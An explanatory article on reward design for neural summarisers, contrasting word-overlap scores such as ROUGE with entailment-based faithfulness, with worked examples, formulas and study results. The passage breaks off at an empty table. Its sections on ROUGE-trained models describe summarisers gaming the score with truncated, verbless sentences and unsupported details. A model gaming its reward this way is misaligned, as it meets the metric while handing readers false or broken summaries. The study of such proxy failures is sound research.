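# Reward design for summarisation: word overlap against faithfulness to the source

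## How is a summariser trained, and how are its summaries scored?

An automatic summariser is a program that shortens a text while keeping its most important information. Modern summarisers are neural networks that write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers usually train the network first on many documents paired with human-written summaries, which it learns to predict. Some developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the network writes its own summaries, a program scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The score is called the reward, and reward design means choosing what it measures. For years researchers mostly measured how many words a summary shared with a human-written one. Later they began to measure whether the document supports what the summary states.

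The source is the document to be summarised. The reference summary is the dataset's existing summary of that document, which a program can compare with a new one.

### Copying, rewriting and adding

An extractive summariser copies sentences or phrases from the source. An abstractive summariser writes new sentences, which can be shorter than any in the source and can combine facts from several places. Copying mostly guarantees that the summary agrees with the source, as Cao noted in *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency* (2021). Abstractive models, however, readily produce fluent statements that have no basis in the source.

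A statement without a basis in the text may still be true. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, give the case of a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, who had just won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One model's summary spoke of "Zac Goldwin's bid to become Labour's candidate in the 2016 London mayoral election". The election did take place in 2016, but the article never mentions the year. The detail "2016" therefore has factuality, which is truth about the world, and lacks faithfulness, which is support in the source. "Goldwin" has neither. (Many papers write "factual consistency" where they mean faithfulness, which invites confusion.)

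Unsupported content, whether true or false, is usually called hallucination. Maynez and colleagues call it intrinsic when the model misuses material from the source. For example, another system called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor", when the article names him as a likely rival. They call it extrinsic when the material comes from outside the source, as the year did.

Maynez and colleagues found more than 90% of extrinsic hallucinations to be wrong. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual!*, found a much lower share in a newer model, BART. They checked 2,838 names, places, dates and numbers in 800 of its summaries and found 441 that were absent from the source but true, and 421 that were absent and either false or impossible to confirm. The two studies used different models, and one counted whole spans of text while the other counted single entities, so the figures do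 not directly contradict each other. Both groups of researchers are willing to accept true additions because background knowledge can help a reader, though Maynez and colleagues concede that the field has no consensus. A reward for strict faithfulness penalises true additions such as "2016" along with false ones such as "Goldwin".

### Where the reference summaries come from

Most of the experiments on these rewards use one of three English datasets, and the datasets differ in how much copying they invite.

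CNN/Daily Mail pairs news articles with the bullet-point highlights published beside them, joined into a summary of several sentences. A standard version has 287,113 articles for training, 13,368 for validation and 11,490 for testing. After truncation, articles average 632 tokens and summaries 53. The highlights are largely copied from the article, so extraction works very well on this dataset. Human judges in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) even preferred an article's first three sentences to its reference summary.

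XSum, short for "extreme summarisation", consists of 226,711 BBC articles. The introductory sentence of each article serves as the reference summary, and the rest is the source. A sentence copied from the source rarely matches the introduction, so a model has to rewrite. Because a journalist may put a fact in the first sentence and never repeat it, many reference summaries contain details the source doesn't support.

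The TL;DR ("too long; didn't read") dataset comes from Reddit, where people often end a long post with a one-line summary. The original collection holds about 3 million posts. Stiennon and colleagues filtered it down to 123,169, keeping only posts whose summaries had between 24 and 48 tokens to reduce the effect of length on quality judgments. A typical post asks for advice. In one, a nervous 20-year-old describes an upcoming first date at the beach and asks what to bring. Simply extracting sentences from such posts tends to produce poor summaries.

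### Scoring by overlap: ROUGE

ROUGE is a family of scores that compare a generated summary with a reference summary. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words. In general, for sequences of *n* words (n-grams), precision *P* is the share of the generated summary's n-grams that also occur in the reference, and recall *R* is the share of the reference's n-grams that the generated summary recovers:

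$$P = \frac{\text{shared } n\text{-grams}}{n\text{-grams in generated summary}}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{shared } n\text{-grams}}{n\text{-grams in reference summary}}$$

Recall alone would favour very long summaries and precision alone very short ones. Researchers therefore usually report their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Instead of counting shared n-grams, ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. It divides the length of that series by the number of words in each text to get precision and recall.

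Take the reference "the council closed the old bridge on Monday" and the summary "the council closed the bridge". All five words of the summary occur in the reference, which has eight, so ROUGE-1 has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.625 and an F1 of 0.77. Three of the summary's four word pairs occur among the reference's seven, for a ROUGE-2 F1 of 0.55. The longest common subsequence is the whole summary, and ROUGE-L comes to 0.77 again. (Papers usually multiply these numbers by 100.)

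Changing one word to give "the council opened the bridge" makes the statement false, but ROUGE-1 still gives it 0.62. The accurate paraphrase "officials shut the crossing" gets 0.17 because it shares only the word "the" with the reference. The formula doesn't take meaning or the source into account.

### Scoring by support: entailment

A summary is faithful if its source entails it, meaning that the summary must be true if the source is. For example, "The council closed the old bridge on Monday" entails "the bridge closed", but it does not entail "the bridge was unsafe", even if that is likely.

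Programs that predict this relation are called natural language inference (NLI) classifiers. Such a classifier takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and returns the probability that the premise entails the hypothesis. Many also divide the remaining probability between contradiction and a neutral verdict. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) turned a classifier into a reward by giving it the source as premise and the whole summary as hypothesis. Their classifier is a language model that outputs the character 1 for entailment or 0 for no entailment. They used a probability threshold of 0.5 for yes-or-no decisions and the logarithm of the probability for training. A summary with a 0.9 probability of entailment thus receives a reward of about −0.1, and one with a probability of 0.01 receives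 about −4.6.

This calculation doesn't use a reference summary, so developers can train on documents that nobody has summarised. However, the result depends entirely on the classifier, which makes mistakes.

### Learning by imitation, and its two defects

The first stage of training, imitation, has a precise form. Write *x* for the source and $y^*_1, \dots, y^*_n$ for the tokens of the reference summary. Maximum-likelihood training adjusts the network to minimise

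$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y^*_t \mid y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{t-1}, x)$$

At each position, the network receives the source and the reference summary up to that point. The less probability it gives to the correct next token, the higher the loss. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30.

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, give two reasons why a low loss need not mean a good summary. One is exposure bias. During training the network always continues from a correct beginning, but in use it continues from its own words. After one bad choice it is in a situation that training never covered, where further errors accumulate.

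The other defect is that the loss differs from the score later used to judge the summary. A source has many good summaries, with different words or sentence order, but the loss treats only the one in the dataset as correct. ROUGE allows for some of that variation. The loss also ignores how serious an error is. Stiennon and colleagues point out that it makes no distinction between inventing a fact and picking the wrong one of several synonyms. Both errors add the same amount to the loss if the network gave the reference token the same probability in each case.

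### From a score to a training signal

Training a summariser directly on the score used to evaluate it is difficult because neural networks learn by gradient descent. A program computes how the loss would change if each of the network's parameters moved slightly, then adjusts each one to reduce the loss. A slight change in the parameters changes the probabilities of words, but the summary stays the same until one word becomes more probable than another, and then the ROUGE score jumps. Between jumps the derivative is zero, so it doesn't show which way to move the parameters. A classifier's verdict has the same problem, because its input is also a series of discrete word choices.

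Reinforcement learning gets around this by optimising the average score over all the summaries that the network might write. In this setting the network is called the policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its parameters. With $R(y)$ for the reward of summary *y*, the objective is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(y)$$

Each summary's reward is a fixed number, but its probability changes smoothly with the model's parameters, and so does the average reward. If only two summaries were possible, with rewards of 0.6 and 0.2, and the first had probability *p*, the average reward would be 0.2 + 0.4*p*, which has a slope of 0.4 with respect to *p*.

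Nobody can add up all possible summaries, so the slope has to come from samples. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, go through the steps. The derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, and substituting this gives

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right]$$

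This is the policy gradient. The program has the policy write a summary, scores it, and raises the probability of each of its tokens in proportion to the score. The update uses only the reward's value, not its derivative, so the reward can come from a word count, a classifier or a model of human preferences. Because the policy trains on its own output, the procedure also addresses exposure bias.

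In this raw form the method is very noisy. ROUGE is never negative, so every sampled summary gets a push upwards, including the bad ones, and only over many samples do the good ones pull ahead. The cure is to subtract a baseline *b*, a guess at the reward to expect for this source:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ (R(y) - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right]$$

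The difference $R(y) - b$ is called the advantage. If the baseline *b* is the policy's average reward on a source, say 0.4, training makes a summary with a reward of 0.3 less probable. Subtracting *b* leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as *b* does not depend on the sampled summary, because the probabilities of all summaries add up to one, so their derivatives add up to zero. A second network, the critic, can supply the baseline by predicting the reward. Paulus and colleagues instead used the reward of the summary the policy produces by picking the most likely word at every step.

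### Keeping the policy near its starting point

A policy that only maximises a score will sooner or later find texts that score well and read badly. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, the anchor model, and charge the policy for departing from it. Stiennon and colleagues use the reward

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{anchor}}(y \mid x)}$$

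where *r* is the score itself and β sets the price. Averaged over the policy's own summaries, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which is zero only when they agree completely; hence the name KL penalty. Stiennon and colleagues give two purposes for it. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the summaries similar to those on which the scoring model learned to judge.

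A little algebra shows what the penalty does to the end result. The best possible policy under this reward gives each summary a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{anchor}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If one summary scores 0.1 higher than another, the odds that the policy writes it rather than the other are multiplied by about 2.7 when β is 0.1, but only by about 1.1 when β is 1. The policy's summaries are therefore a compromise between the score and the anchor model's tendencies, including any flaws that model learned from the reference summaries.

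### Scoring summaries against each other

A critic is expensive. It is typically about as large as the policy, and it has to predict the final reward from half-finished texts, although the reward usually arrives only at the last token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced a cheaper method under the name Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy writes a group of *G* answers to the same prompt, and the group's own average serves as the baseline:

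$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Every token of answer *i* receives the same advantage $A_i$. If a summary has one invented name and thirty accurate words, the update lowers the probability of all of them alike, and training can single out the name only by comparing many samples. Like the older method proximal policy optimisation (PPO), GRPO removes the incentive to move a token's probability beyond a fixed ratio in one round of updates. It also keeps the KL penalty, but subtracts it directly from the objective instead of from the reward.

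An answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with other answers to the same prompt, so developers often draw many more samples per prompt than with other methods, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question. Work on summaries can use fewer. In *SUMONE*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) drew eight at a time to train a small model that condenses the working history of AI agents. Their reward needs no reference summary. A second model tries to reconstruct hidden parts of the history using the summary, a third judges the reconstruction, and the reward penalises long summaries. In *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) used the same update but rewarded summaries for matching the topics of several sources at a suitable length. In some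 runs they added ROUGE to the reward.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the differences between rewards. Four summaries with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 get advantages of −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4, and four with rewards of 0.39, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.41 get exactly the same ones. Shen and colleagues trace several statistical biases of GRPO to this loss of scale. When all the candidate summaries of a source are about equally good, small errors in the scoring program can decide which of them training reinforces, and the reinforcement is as strong as if the differences in reward were large.

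## How far can word overlap and faithfulness disagree?

As in the example of the council's bridge, word overlap can rank a false summary far above a faithful one. A fuller case has a source of one sentence, its reference summary and two candidates:

- Source: "The company dismissed 200 staff in March."
- Reference: "The company cut 200 jobs in March."
- Summary A: "The company cut 900 jobs in March."
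- Summary B: "Two hundred staff at the firm were dismissed."

Summary A and the reference have seven words each and share six, so precision and recall are both 6/7. The wrong number also keeps two of the six word pairs, "cut 200" and "200 jobs", from matching. Summary B has eight words and shares only "the" with the reference, so its precision is 1/8 and its recall is 1/7.

| | Summary A | Summary B |
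|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 6 | 1 |
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.857 | 0.133 |
| Shared word pairs | 4 | 0 |
| ROUGE-2 F1 | 0.667 | 0 |
| Longest common subsequence | 6 | 1 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.857 | 0.133 |
| Faithful to the source | no | yes |

B is less complete because it leaves out the month, but this explains only part of the gap. With "in March" added at the end, B would share three of its ten words with the reference and have a ROUGE-1 of 0.353, still less than half of A's.

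### Every word has the same weight

Word overlap and faithfulness disagree partly because ROUGE-1 gives "200" the same weight as "the", one word out of seven. The sentence "A company cut 200 jobs in March" has only a wrong article, and it also scores 0.857. ROUGE-2 scores the wrong article higher (0.833) than the wrong number (0.667), but only because a word at either end of a sentence belongs to one pair of adjacent words, while a word in the middle belongs to two. Changing "March" to "May" makes the summary false, but its ROUGE-2 score is 0.833, the same as for the wrong article.

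An error lowers the ROUGE score even less in longer summaries. If a summary of 53 tokens, the average for CNN/Daily Mail, matches its reference except for one number, its ROUGE-1 is still 0.98.

### When the source does not support the reference

The other cause lies in the data. If the reference contains something that the source doesn't, a summariser can only match it by inventing.

Maynez and colleagues measured how often this happens on XSum. They took 500 articles from the test set and collected the reference summary and four models' summaries of each. Three trained annotators read every summary beside its article, marked the words that the article did not support, and labelled each span as intrinsic (misused source material) or extrinsic (material from elsewhere). A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three had marked at least one word in common, so the rates are probably underestimates.

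| Percentage of summaries | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 30.0 |
| TConvS2S | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 30.9 |
| TranS2S | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 | 32.3 |
| BertS2S | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 38.4 |
| Reference | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 | – |

The pointer-generator is a recurrent network that can copy words from the source, and TConvS2S is a convolutional network. TranS2S and BertS2S are both Transformers, but only BertS2S started from a language model pretrained on large amounts of text. The journalists misused source material much less often than any of the models did, but added outside material more often. Maynez and colleagues presumed that these additions were true without checking them.

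The same problem occurs with numbers. Zhao, Cohen and Webber (2020), in *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found at least one date, sum or other quantity in 55% of XSum's summaries, but fewer than 16% of the test references had quantities that also appeared in the article. Literal matching misses some supported quantities, such as "three-car" in a reference whose article mentions "all three vehicles". Even so, a model trained on XSum mostly learns to write numbers it could not have copied from the article.

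A little algebra shows when guessing such details pays. If a summary of *a* words shares *m* of them with a reference of *b* words, its ROUGE-1 F1 is 2*m*/(*a* + *b*). Suppose the summariser adds one more word, which has a probability *p* of matching a word in the reference. The expected score rises if

$$\frac{2(m+p)}{a+b+1} > \frac{2m}{a+b}, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p > \frac{m}{a+b} = \frac{F_1}{2}$$

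An addition therefore raises the expected score whenever its chance of matching the reference exceeds half the current score. At BertS2S's average score of about 0.38, a guess that is right one time in five is enough. For example, the model gained overlap by adding the unsupported "2016" to the Goldsmith summary, because the reference also contains it.

### How well does ROUGE track human judgements?

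Maynez and colleagues compared each automatic score with their annotators' judgements using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation with faithfulness was 0.197 for ROUGE-1 and 0.162 for both ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L. It was much higher, at 0.431, for a classifier's estimate of the probability that the source entails the summary, although the classifier had been trained only on pairs of single sentences.

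Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) ran a larger test in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, which uses "factuality" to mean faithfulness to the article. FRANK contains 2,250 model summaries, 1,250 from CNN/Daily Mail and 1,000 from XSum. Three annotators judged every sentence against the article and named the type of any error. They found at least one error in 43% of the CNN/Daily Mail summaries and 92% of the XSum ones.

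Simple correlations can mislead when datasets differ this much. A score that was merely lower on XSum than on CNN/Daily Mail would seem to detect errors, even if it could not distinguish true summaries from false ones within either dataset. Pagnoni and colleagues therefore calculated partial correlations, which remove the effects of the dataset and the summarisation model. ROUGE-1's partial Pearson correlation with the human judgements was 0.14, so it accounts for about 2% of their remaining variation.

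Early faithfulness checkers were not reliably better than word overlap. FactCC, an entailment-based classifier, had a partial Pearson correlation of 0.36 on CNN/Daily Mail but only 0.07 on XSum, where ROUGE-1 had 0.15.

ROUGE's performance also depends on the kind of error. ROUGE-L did best on content from outside the article, since an invented word is often missing from the reference too. Its correlation was negative for errors about what happened, who was involved, or when and where. The "900" in summary A is one of these errors, because a wrong attribute of a participant is an error about the participant in FRANK's scheme.

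Maynez and colleagues used an entailment classifier to choose among the four models' summaries of each article. Compared with always using BertS2S, this raised the share of faithful summaries from 26.9% to 31.5% and lowered ROUGE-1 from 38.4 to 35.9. Some of this drop was expected because the other three models had much lower ROUGE scores. When they trained the classifier further on the human annotations, 31.7% of the chosen summaries were faithful and ROUGE-1 was 37.3, so more than half of the ROUGE loss was avoidable without giving up the gain in faithfulness.

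### Does comparing meanings help?

Summary B scores badly because ROUGE requires exact matches. BERTScore relaxes this requirement by comparing embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent each word in its context. It pairs each word of the summary with the most similar word of the reference and averages the similarities to get precision. To get recall, it pairs each word of the reference with the most similar word of the summary and averages again. "Firm" can then earn credit for "company", but "900" can also earn credit for "200", because numbers appear in similar contexts.

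The paper that introduced the method, *BERTScore* (2019), acknowledges that a translation with "Tuesday" in place of "Monday" received a high similarity score. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) reports that the metric often does not penalise swapped numbers, pronouns or articles, and that in some examples the score rose slightly. In *FinNuE* (2025), a test on financial text, BERTScore had to rank the variant with the closest number above the one with the most distant number, and it failed in about 17% of cases when the variants followed set rules. When the test compared the size of numerical errors across different sentences, BERTScore was right 48% of the time, no better than chance.

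BERTScore also correlates no better with human judgements of faithfulness than word overlap does. In the study by Maynez and colleagues, its correlation was 0.190, marginally below ROUGE-1's. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020) found BERTScore level with the best word-overlap scores on CNN/Daily Mail and the worst of all the metrics on XSum. On the XSum summaries from that paper, *QuestEval* (2021) reports correlations of 0.025 for BERTScore and 0.132 for ROUGE-1.

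FRANK seems to contradict this, since BERTScore's precision had a partial correlation of 0.27, nearly twice ROUGE-1's. But Pagnoni and colleagues used BERTScore to compare summaries with the source, and ROUGE to compare them with the reference. BERTScore probably did better because the source was the better text to compare with. When summaries are compared with the reference, embeddings score paraphrases like B more fairly, but they do little to penalise A's false number and nothing to correct for references that the source doesn't support.

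### Where the two measures agree

Word overlap and faithfulness agree most when the reference copies the source. A summary that repeats long stretches of such a reference also repeats the source, and copied sentences are rarely false. CNN/Daily Mail comes close to this condition. The pointer-generator model often copied whole sentences on that dataset, and Pagnoni and colleagues found errors in 26% of its summaries. On XSum, they found errors in more than 96% of them. Human raters in *FEQA* (2020) also judged summaries from models trained on CNN/Daily Mail, which were nearly extractive, to be much more faithful than summaries from models trained on XSum.

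It is less clear whether ROUGE is also better at spotting individual errors on such data. *Asking and Answering Questions* found that every metric it tested correlated better with human judgements on CNN/Daily Mail than on XSum. *QAFactEval* (2021) shows the same pattern for a variant of BERTScore, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.50 on two sets of CNN/Daily Mail summaries and 0.15 and 0.20 on two sets from XSum. In FRANK, however, ROUGE-1's partial correlation was 0.12 on CNN/Daily Mail and 0.15 on XSum. Copying apparently makes a model's summaries more faithful as a group but does little to help ROUGE identify the unfaithful ones.

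A better model can also improve on both measures. BertS2S had the highest ROUGE scores of the four models on XSum and the most faithful summaries. In the Goldsmith example, its sentence "Zac Goldsmith has been chosen to contest the London mayoral election" was faithful and had the highest ROUGE-1, 66.7. But the pointer-generator scored 45.7 with an unfaithful summary in which "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had been elected mayor. A large difference in ROUGE between two models may therefore reflect a difference in faithfulness, but a small one is weak evidence of one, since TranS2S scored slightly above the pointer-generator and was faithful less often.

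Checking numbers can also improve both word overlap and faithfulness. Zhao and colleagues built a program that picks, from a model's candidate summaries, the one whose quantities seem best supported. For three summarisers, ROUGE precision rose by more than recall fell, and F1 went up. An unsupported number often doesn't match the reference either, so avoiding it improves the overlap. But the program's training examples labelled every reference as verified, including those with numbers absent from the article, so some of the gain may come from choosing summaries that resemble references.

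### References and newer models

The models in these studies date from 2020 or earlier. In more recent comparisons, low overlap often accompanies high consistency with the source. In *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries*, Gilhuly and Shahzad (2025) tested seven summarisers on 6,370 BBC articles from XL-Sum, a dataset built much like XSum. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo split each summary into single facts and check each fact against the article. The summarisers' average consistency was between 0.85 and 0.90, while the reference summaries averaged 0.69. Yet the summarisers' ROUGE-1 against those references was only 0.13 to 0.27, partly because their summaries were about two to three times as long.

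The checker was imperfect. TextRank, an algorithm that copies two whole sentences from the article, had the lowest ROUGE-1 of the seven and a consistency of 0.88, which should have been near 1. An error of that size cannot explain the references' much lower consistency. The XL-Sum paper independently reports that a manual review found unsupported information in 37% of the English references checked.

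The problem is how such datasets obtain their references. When Gilhuly and Shahzad ran the same check on carefully written human summaries from another benchmark, consistency was 0.86, similar to the models' scores. For *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023), freelance writers summarised 50 articles from CNN/Daily Mail and 50 from XSum, and raters judged their summaries much better than the original references.

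Overlap scores can still favour human wording. In *Not too long do read* (2025), a comparison of very short summaries of scientific papers, human authors matched the researcher-written references better than language models did on ROUGE and BERTScore. Language models scored higher on two other similarity measures, METEOR and MoverScore. The human authors may have had an advantage because they could draw on the full papers, not just the abstracts.

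The strongest recent evidence on faithfulness favours the references. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared references from five datasets with summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models. Human raters, who did not know which summary was which, found the references more faithful. When GPT-5.4 checked the summaries against the source alone, the references also scored higher on four of the datasets, which cover Chinese novels, news, scientific talks and European Union law. Their scores there were between 0.80 and 0.85, about 0.06 above the models' average. The models date from spring 2026, and later ones may do better.

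On the fifth dataset, SciNews, the order was reversed, with the references scoring 0.69 and the models averaging 0.74. SciNews uses news articles as the reference summaries of research papers, and journalists add background for general readers, much as the BBC's writers do. When Liu and colleagues let the checkers consult the web as well as the paper, the references' score rose to about its level on the other datasets, so most of the unsupported material was evidently true.

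## What does a model learn when it is rewarded for word overlap?

In 2017 Paulus and colleagues trained a news summariser directly on ROUGE-L. In their method, self-critical training, the network samples a summary by drawing each word at random according to its probabilities. The baseline is the score of its greedy summary, in which it always takes the most probable word. With $y^s$ for the sampled summary, $\hat{y}$ for the greedy one and *r* for the ROUGE-L score, the loss is

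$$L_{RL} = \big(r(\hat{y}) - r(y^s)\big) \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y^s_t \mid y^s_1, \dots, y^s_{t-1}, x)$$

If the sample scores higher than the greedy summary, the bracket is negative, and training lowers the loss by raising the probability of every word in the sample. If the sample scores lower, training makes its words less probable. The greedy summary is close to what the network produces in use, so training reinforces only samples that score higher than the network's current output.

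### One update with a false summary

Suppose the source is the sentence about the 200 dismissed staff. The greedy output is the faithful summary B ("Two hundred staff at the firm were dismissed"), which has a ROUGE-L of 0.133, and the sample is summary A ("The company cut 900 jobs in March"), which scores 0.857. The advantage is 0.724, so one training step raises the probability of all seven words of A, including "900". If B were the sample and A the greedy output, the advantage would be −0.724, and training would make the faithful summary less probable.

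Over many samples, the network can still learn the right number. If A is the greedy output and the network samples the reference sentence, with "200", the sample scores 1 and gets an advantage of 0.143. The reward therefore favours the correct number, but only about a fifth as strongly as it favours A over B. It favours "200" only because the reference contains it. If the reference gave a figure that the source doesn't support, the same advantage would push the network towards that figure.

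### Higher scores, broken sentences

Paulus and colleagues first trained a recurrent network on CNN/Daily Mail by maximum likelihood. They then continued training with either the self-critical loss alone or a mixture of the self-critical and maximum-likelihood losses. For 100 test articles, five crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 10 without knowing which model wrote it.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
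|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Pure reinforcement learning gave the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L and by far the worst readability. The most common fault was a string of short, truncated sentences towards the end. For an article about Jenson Button, a Formula One driver who could not start the Bahrain Grand Prix, the reinforced model's summary began well but broke down into "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." That summary had a ROUGE-1 of 50.0, compared with 41.6 for the likelihood-trained model's summary and 44.0 for the summary from the model trained on both objectives.

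The way ROUGE-L is calculated probably explains these endings. As with ROUGE-1, adding a word raises the expected score if the word's chance of extending the match is more than half the current score. At a ROUGE-L of 0.39, a one-in-five chance is enough. Names and stock phrases from the article can often meet that threshold, and ROUGE-L has no penalty for a sentence without a verb.

When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length, and many stopped in mid-sentence. The model may have kept writing because ROUGE-2 scores are low, about 0.16 on this dataset. At that level, adding a word raises the expected score if the word pair it completes has more than an 8% chance of matching one in the reference summary.

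### What the mixture adds

The mixed loss is a weighted sum of the self-critical loss and the maximum-likelihood loss:

$$L_{mixed} = \gamma L_{RL} + (1 - \gamma) L_{ML}, \qquad \gamma = 0.9984$$

The likelihood loss has a weight of only 0.0016, but it influences training more than that number suggests. Paulus and colleagues describe γ, which sets this weight, as a scaling factor for two losses of different magnitude. The self-critical loss contains the difference between two ROUGE scores, which is often small and can be positive or negative. The likelihood loss adds a positive amount for every word of the reference and always pushes the model towards the reference.

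The mixture kept a little over half the gain in ROUGE-1 and scored highest for readability and relevance. On a second dataset, from the *New York Times*, it kept nearly all the gain. ROUGE-1 was 44.26 for maximum likelihood, 47.22 for pure reinforcement learning and 47.03 for the mixture. Like a KL penalty, the likelihood loss keeps the network close to normal language, but it pulls the network towards the reference summaries, including any unsupported details in them, whereas a KL penalty pulls it towards the anchor model.

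Other groups had mixed results with the same method. *Closed-Book Training to Improve Summarization Encoder Memory* (Jiang and Bansal, 2018) used a mixed loss with a ROUGE-L reward, which raised the ROUGE-1 of a pointer-generator on CNN/Daily Mail only from 39.22 to 39.59. The gain was larger on DUC-2002, 567 news articles that the model had not trained on, where ROUGE-1 rose from 37.15 to 39.92. The model had therefore learned something from the reward that carried over to other news summaries.

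Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019) found a much worse trade-off on CNN/Daily Mail in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*. Rewarding ROUGE-L raised it from 37.4 to 41.6, but readability, as rated by three people on 50 articles, fell from 7.07 to 2.14. The loss also included a likelihood term, so adding one does not guarantee readable text.

They also measured how much of the article a reader could recover from the summary. A program blanked out names in the article's sentences, and a question-answering model tried to fill them in from the summary alone. Its score fell from 14.9 to 13.6 after the summariser was trained on ROUGE-L. The summaries contained more of the reference's words but apparently less usable information from the source.

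A better starting model and a KL penalty seem to prevent the worst of this. In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned T5, a pretrained language model, on reference summaries. They then rewarded it for one automatic metric at a time, such as ROUGE. On CNN/Daily Mail, human raters judged the resulting summaries better than those of the model that had only been fine-tuned, so rewarding overlap does not always produce broken sentences. Repetition may be harder to avoid. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019), a system trained on ROUGE-L repeated itself in six of 20 summaries, while the same system trained on a reward learned from human ratings did so in two.

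### What the raters did not judge

Paulus and colleagues asked their raters how well written each summary was and how well it captured the important parts of the article, but not whether its statements were true to the article. A fluent summary with one wrong number could get high marks on both questions, so the study cannot show whether the ROUGE reward improved or harmed faithfulness.

The summaries of the Button article illustrate the gap. The model trained only with reinforcement learning wrote that Button finished ahead of Nico Rosberg in a race that Button never started. The mixed model, which had the best marks overall, wrote "Button was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain". That sentence is grammatical and on topic, but the claim does not appear in the article.

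### Chest X-rays: when overlap improved the facts

The best case for the overlap reward comes from hospitals. A radiologist examining a chest X-ray records detailed findings, then writes a short summary called the impression. In *Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary*, Zhang, Merck and colleagues (2019) trained a pointer-generator to write the impression from the findings and the patient's background. About 30% of the summaries from an earlier model of this kind contained factual errors.

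They added a reward for correct facts, which works in three steps:

1. A rule-based program, the CheXpert labeler, reads the reference impression and records whether each item on a fixed list of observations, such as pneumonia or a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), is present.
2. The program does the same for the generated summary.
3. The reward is the share of observations on which the two records agree.

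This early faithfulness reward compares the summary with the reference rather than the source, and it penalises omitting a disease as much as inventing one. The labeler was less accurate on the findings, which radiologists write in a different style.

The full reward adds ROUGE-L, and the loss also keeps a likelihood term:

$$L = 0.97\, L_{ROUGE} + 0.97\, L_{facts} + 0.03\, L_{ML}$$

The first two terms are self-critical losses like that of Paulus and colleagues, one for each reward.

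An example from the paper shows how strongly ROUGE still affects this sum. The reference summary includes a pneumothorax and fluid around both lungs. One candidate wrongly rules out the pneumothorax and has a ROUGE-L of 0.77, while another gets both facts right in different words and has 0.44. The false candidate still matches the reference on eight of the nine listed observations, so its fact score is 0.89, compared with 1 for the correct candidate. The weighted total is 1.61 for the false candidate and 1.40 for the correct one. The fact reward can determine which of two similarly worded summaries ranks higher, but it cannot outweigh a large difference in overlap.

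Zhang and colleagues used 130,850 reports from Stanford University Hospital and 139,654 from Rhode Island Hospital, training on older reports and testing on newer ones. For each observation, they calculated an F1 score comparing the generated summaries with the references across the test set, then averaged the scores. A model that never mentions a rare disease would do badly on this measure, even though it would agree with most references.

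| Training | Stanford: ROUGE-L | Stanford: factual F1 | Rhode Island: ROUGE-L | Rhode Island: factual F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
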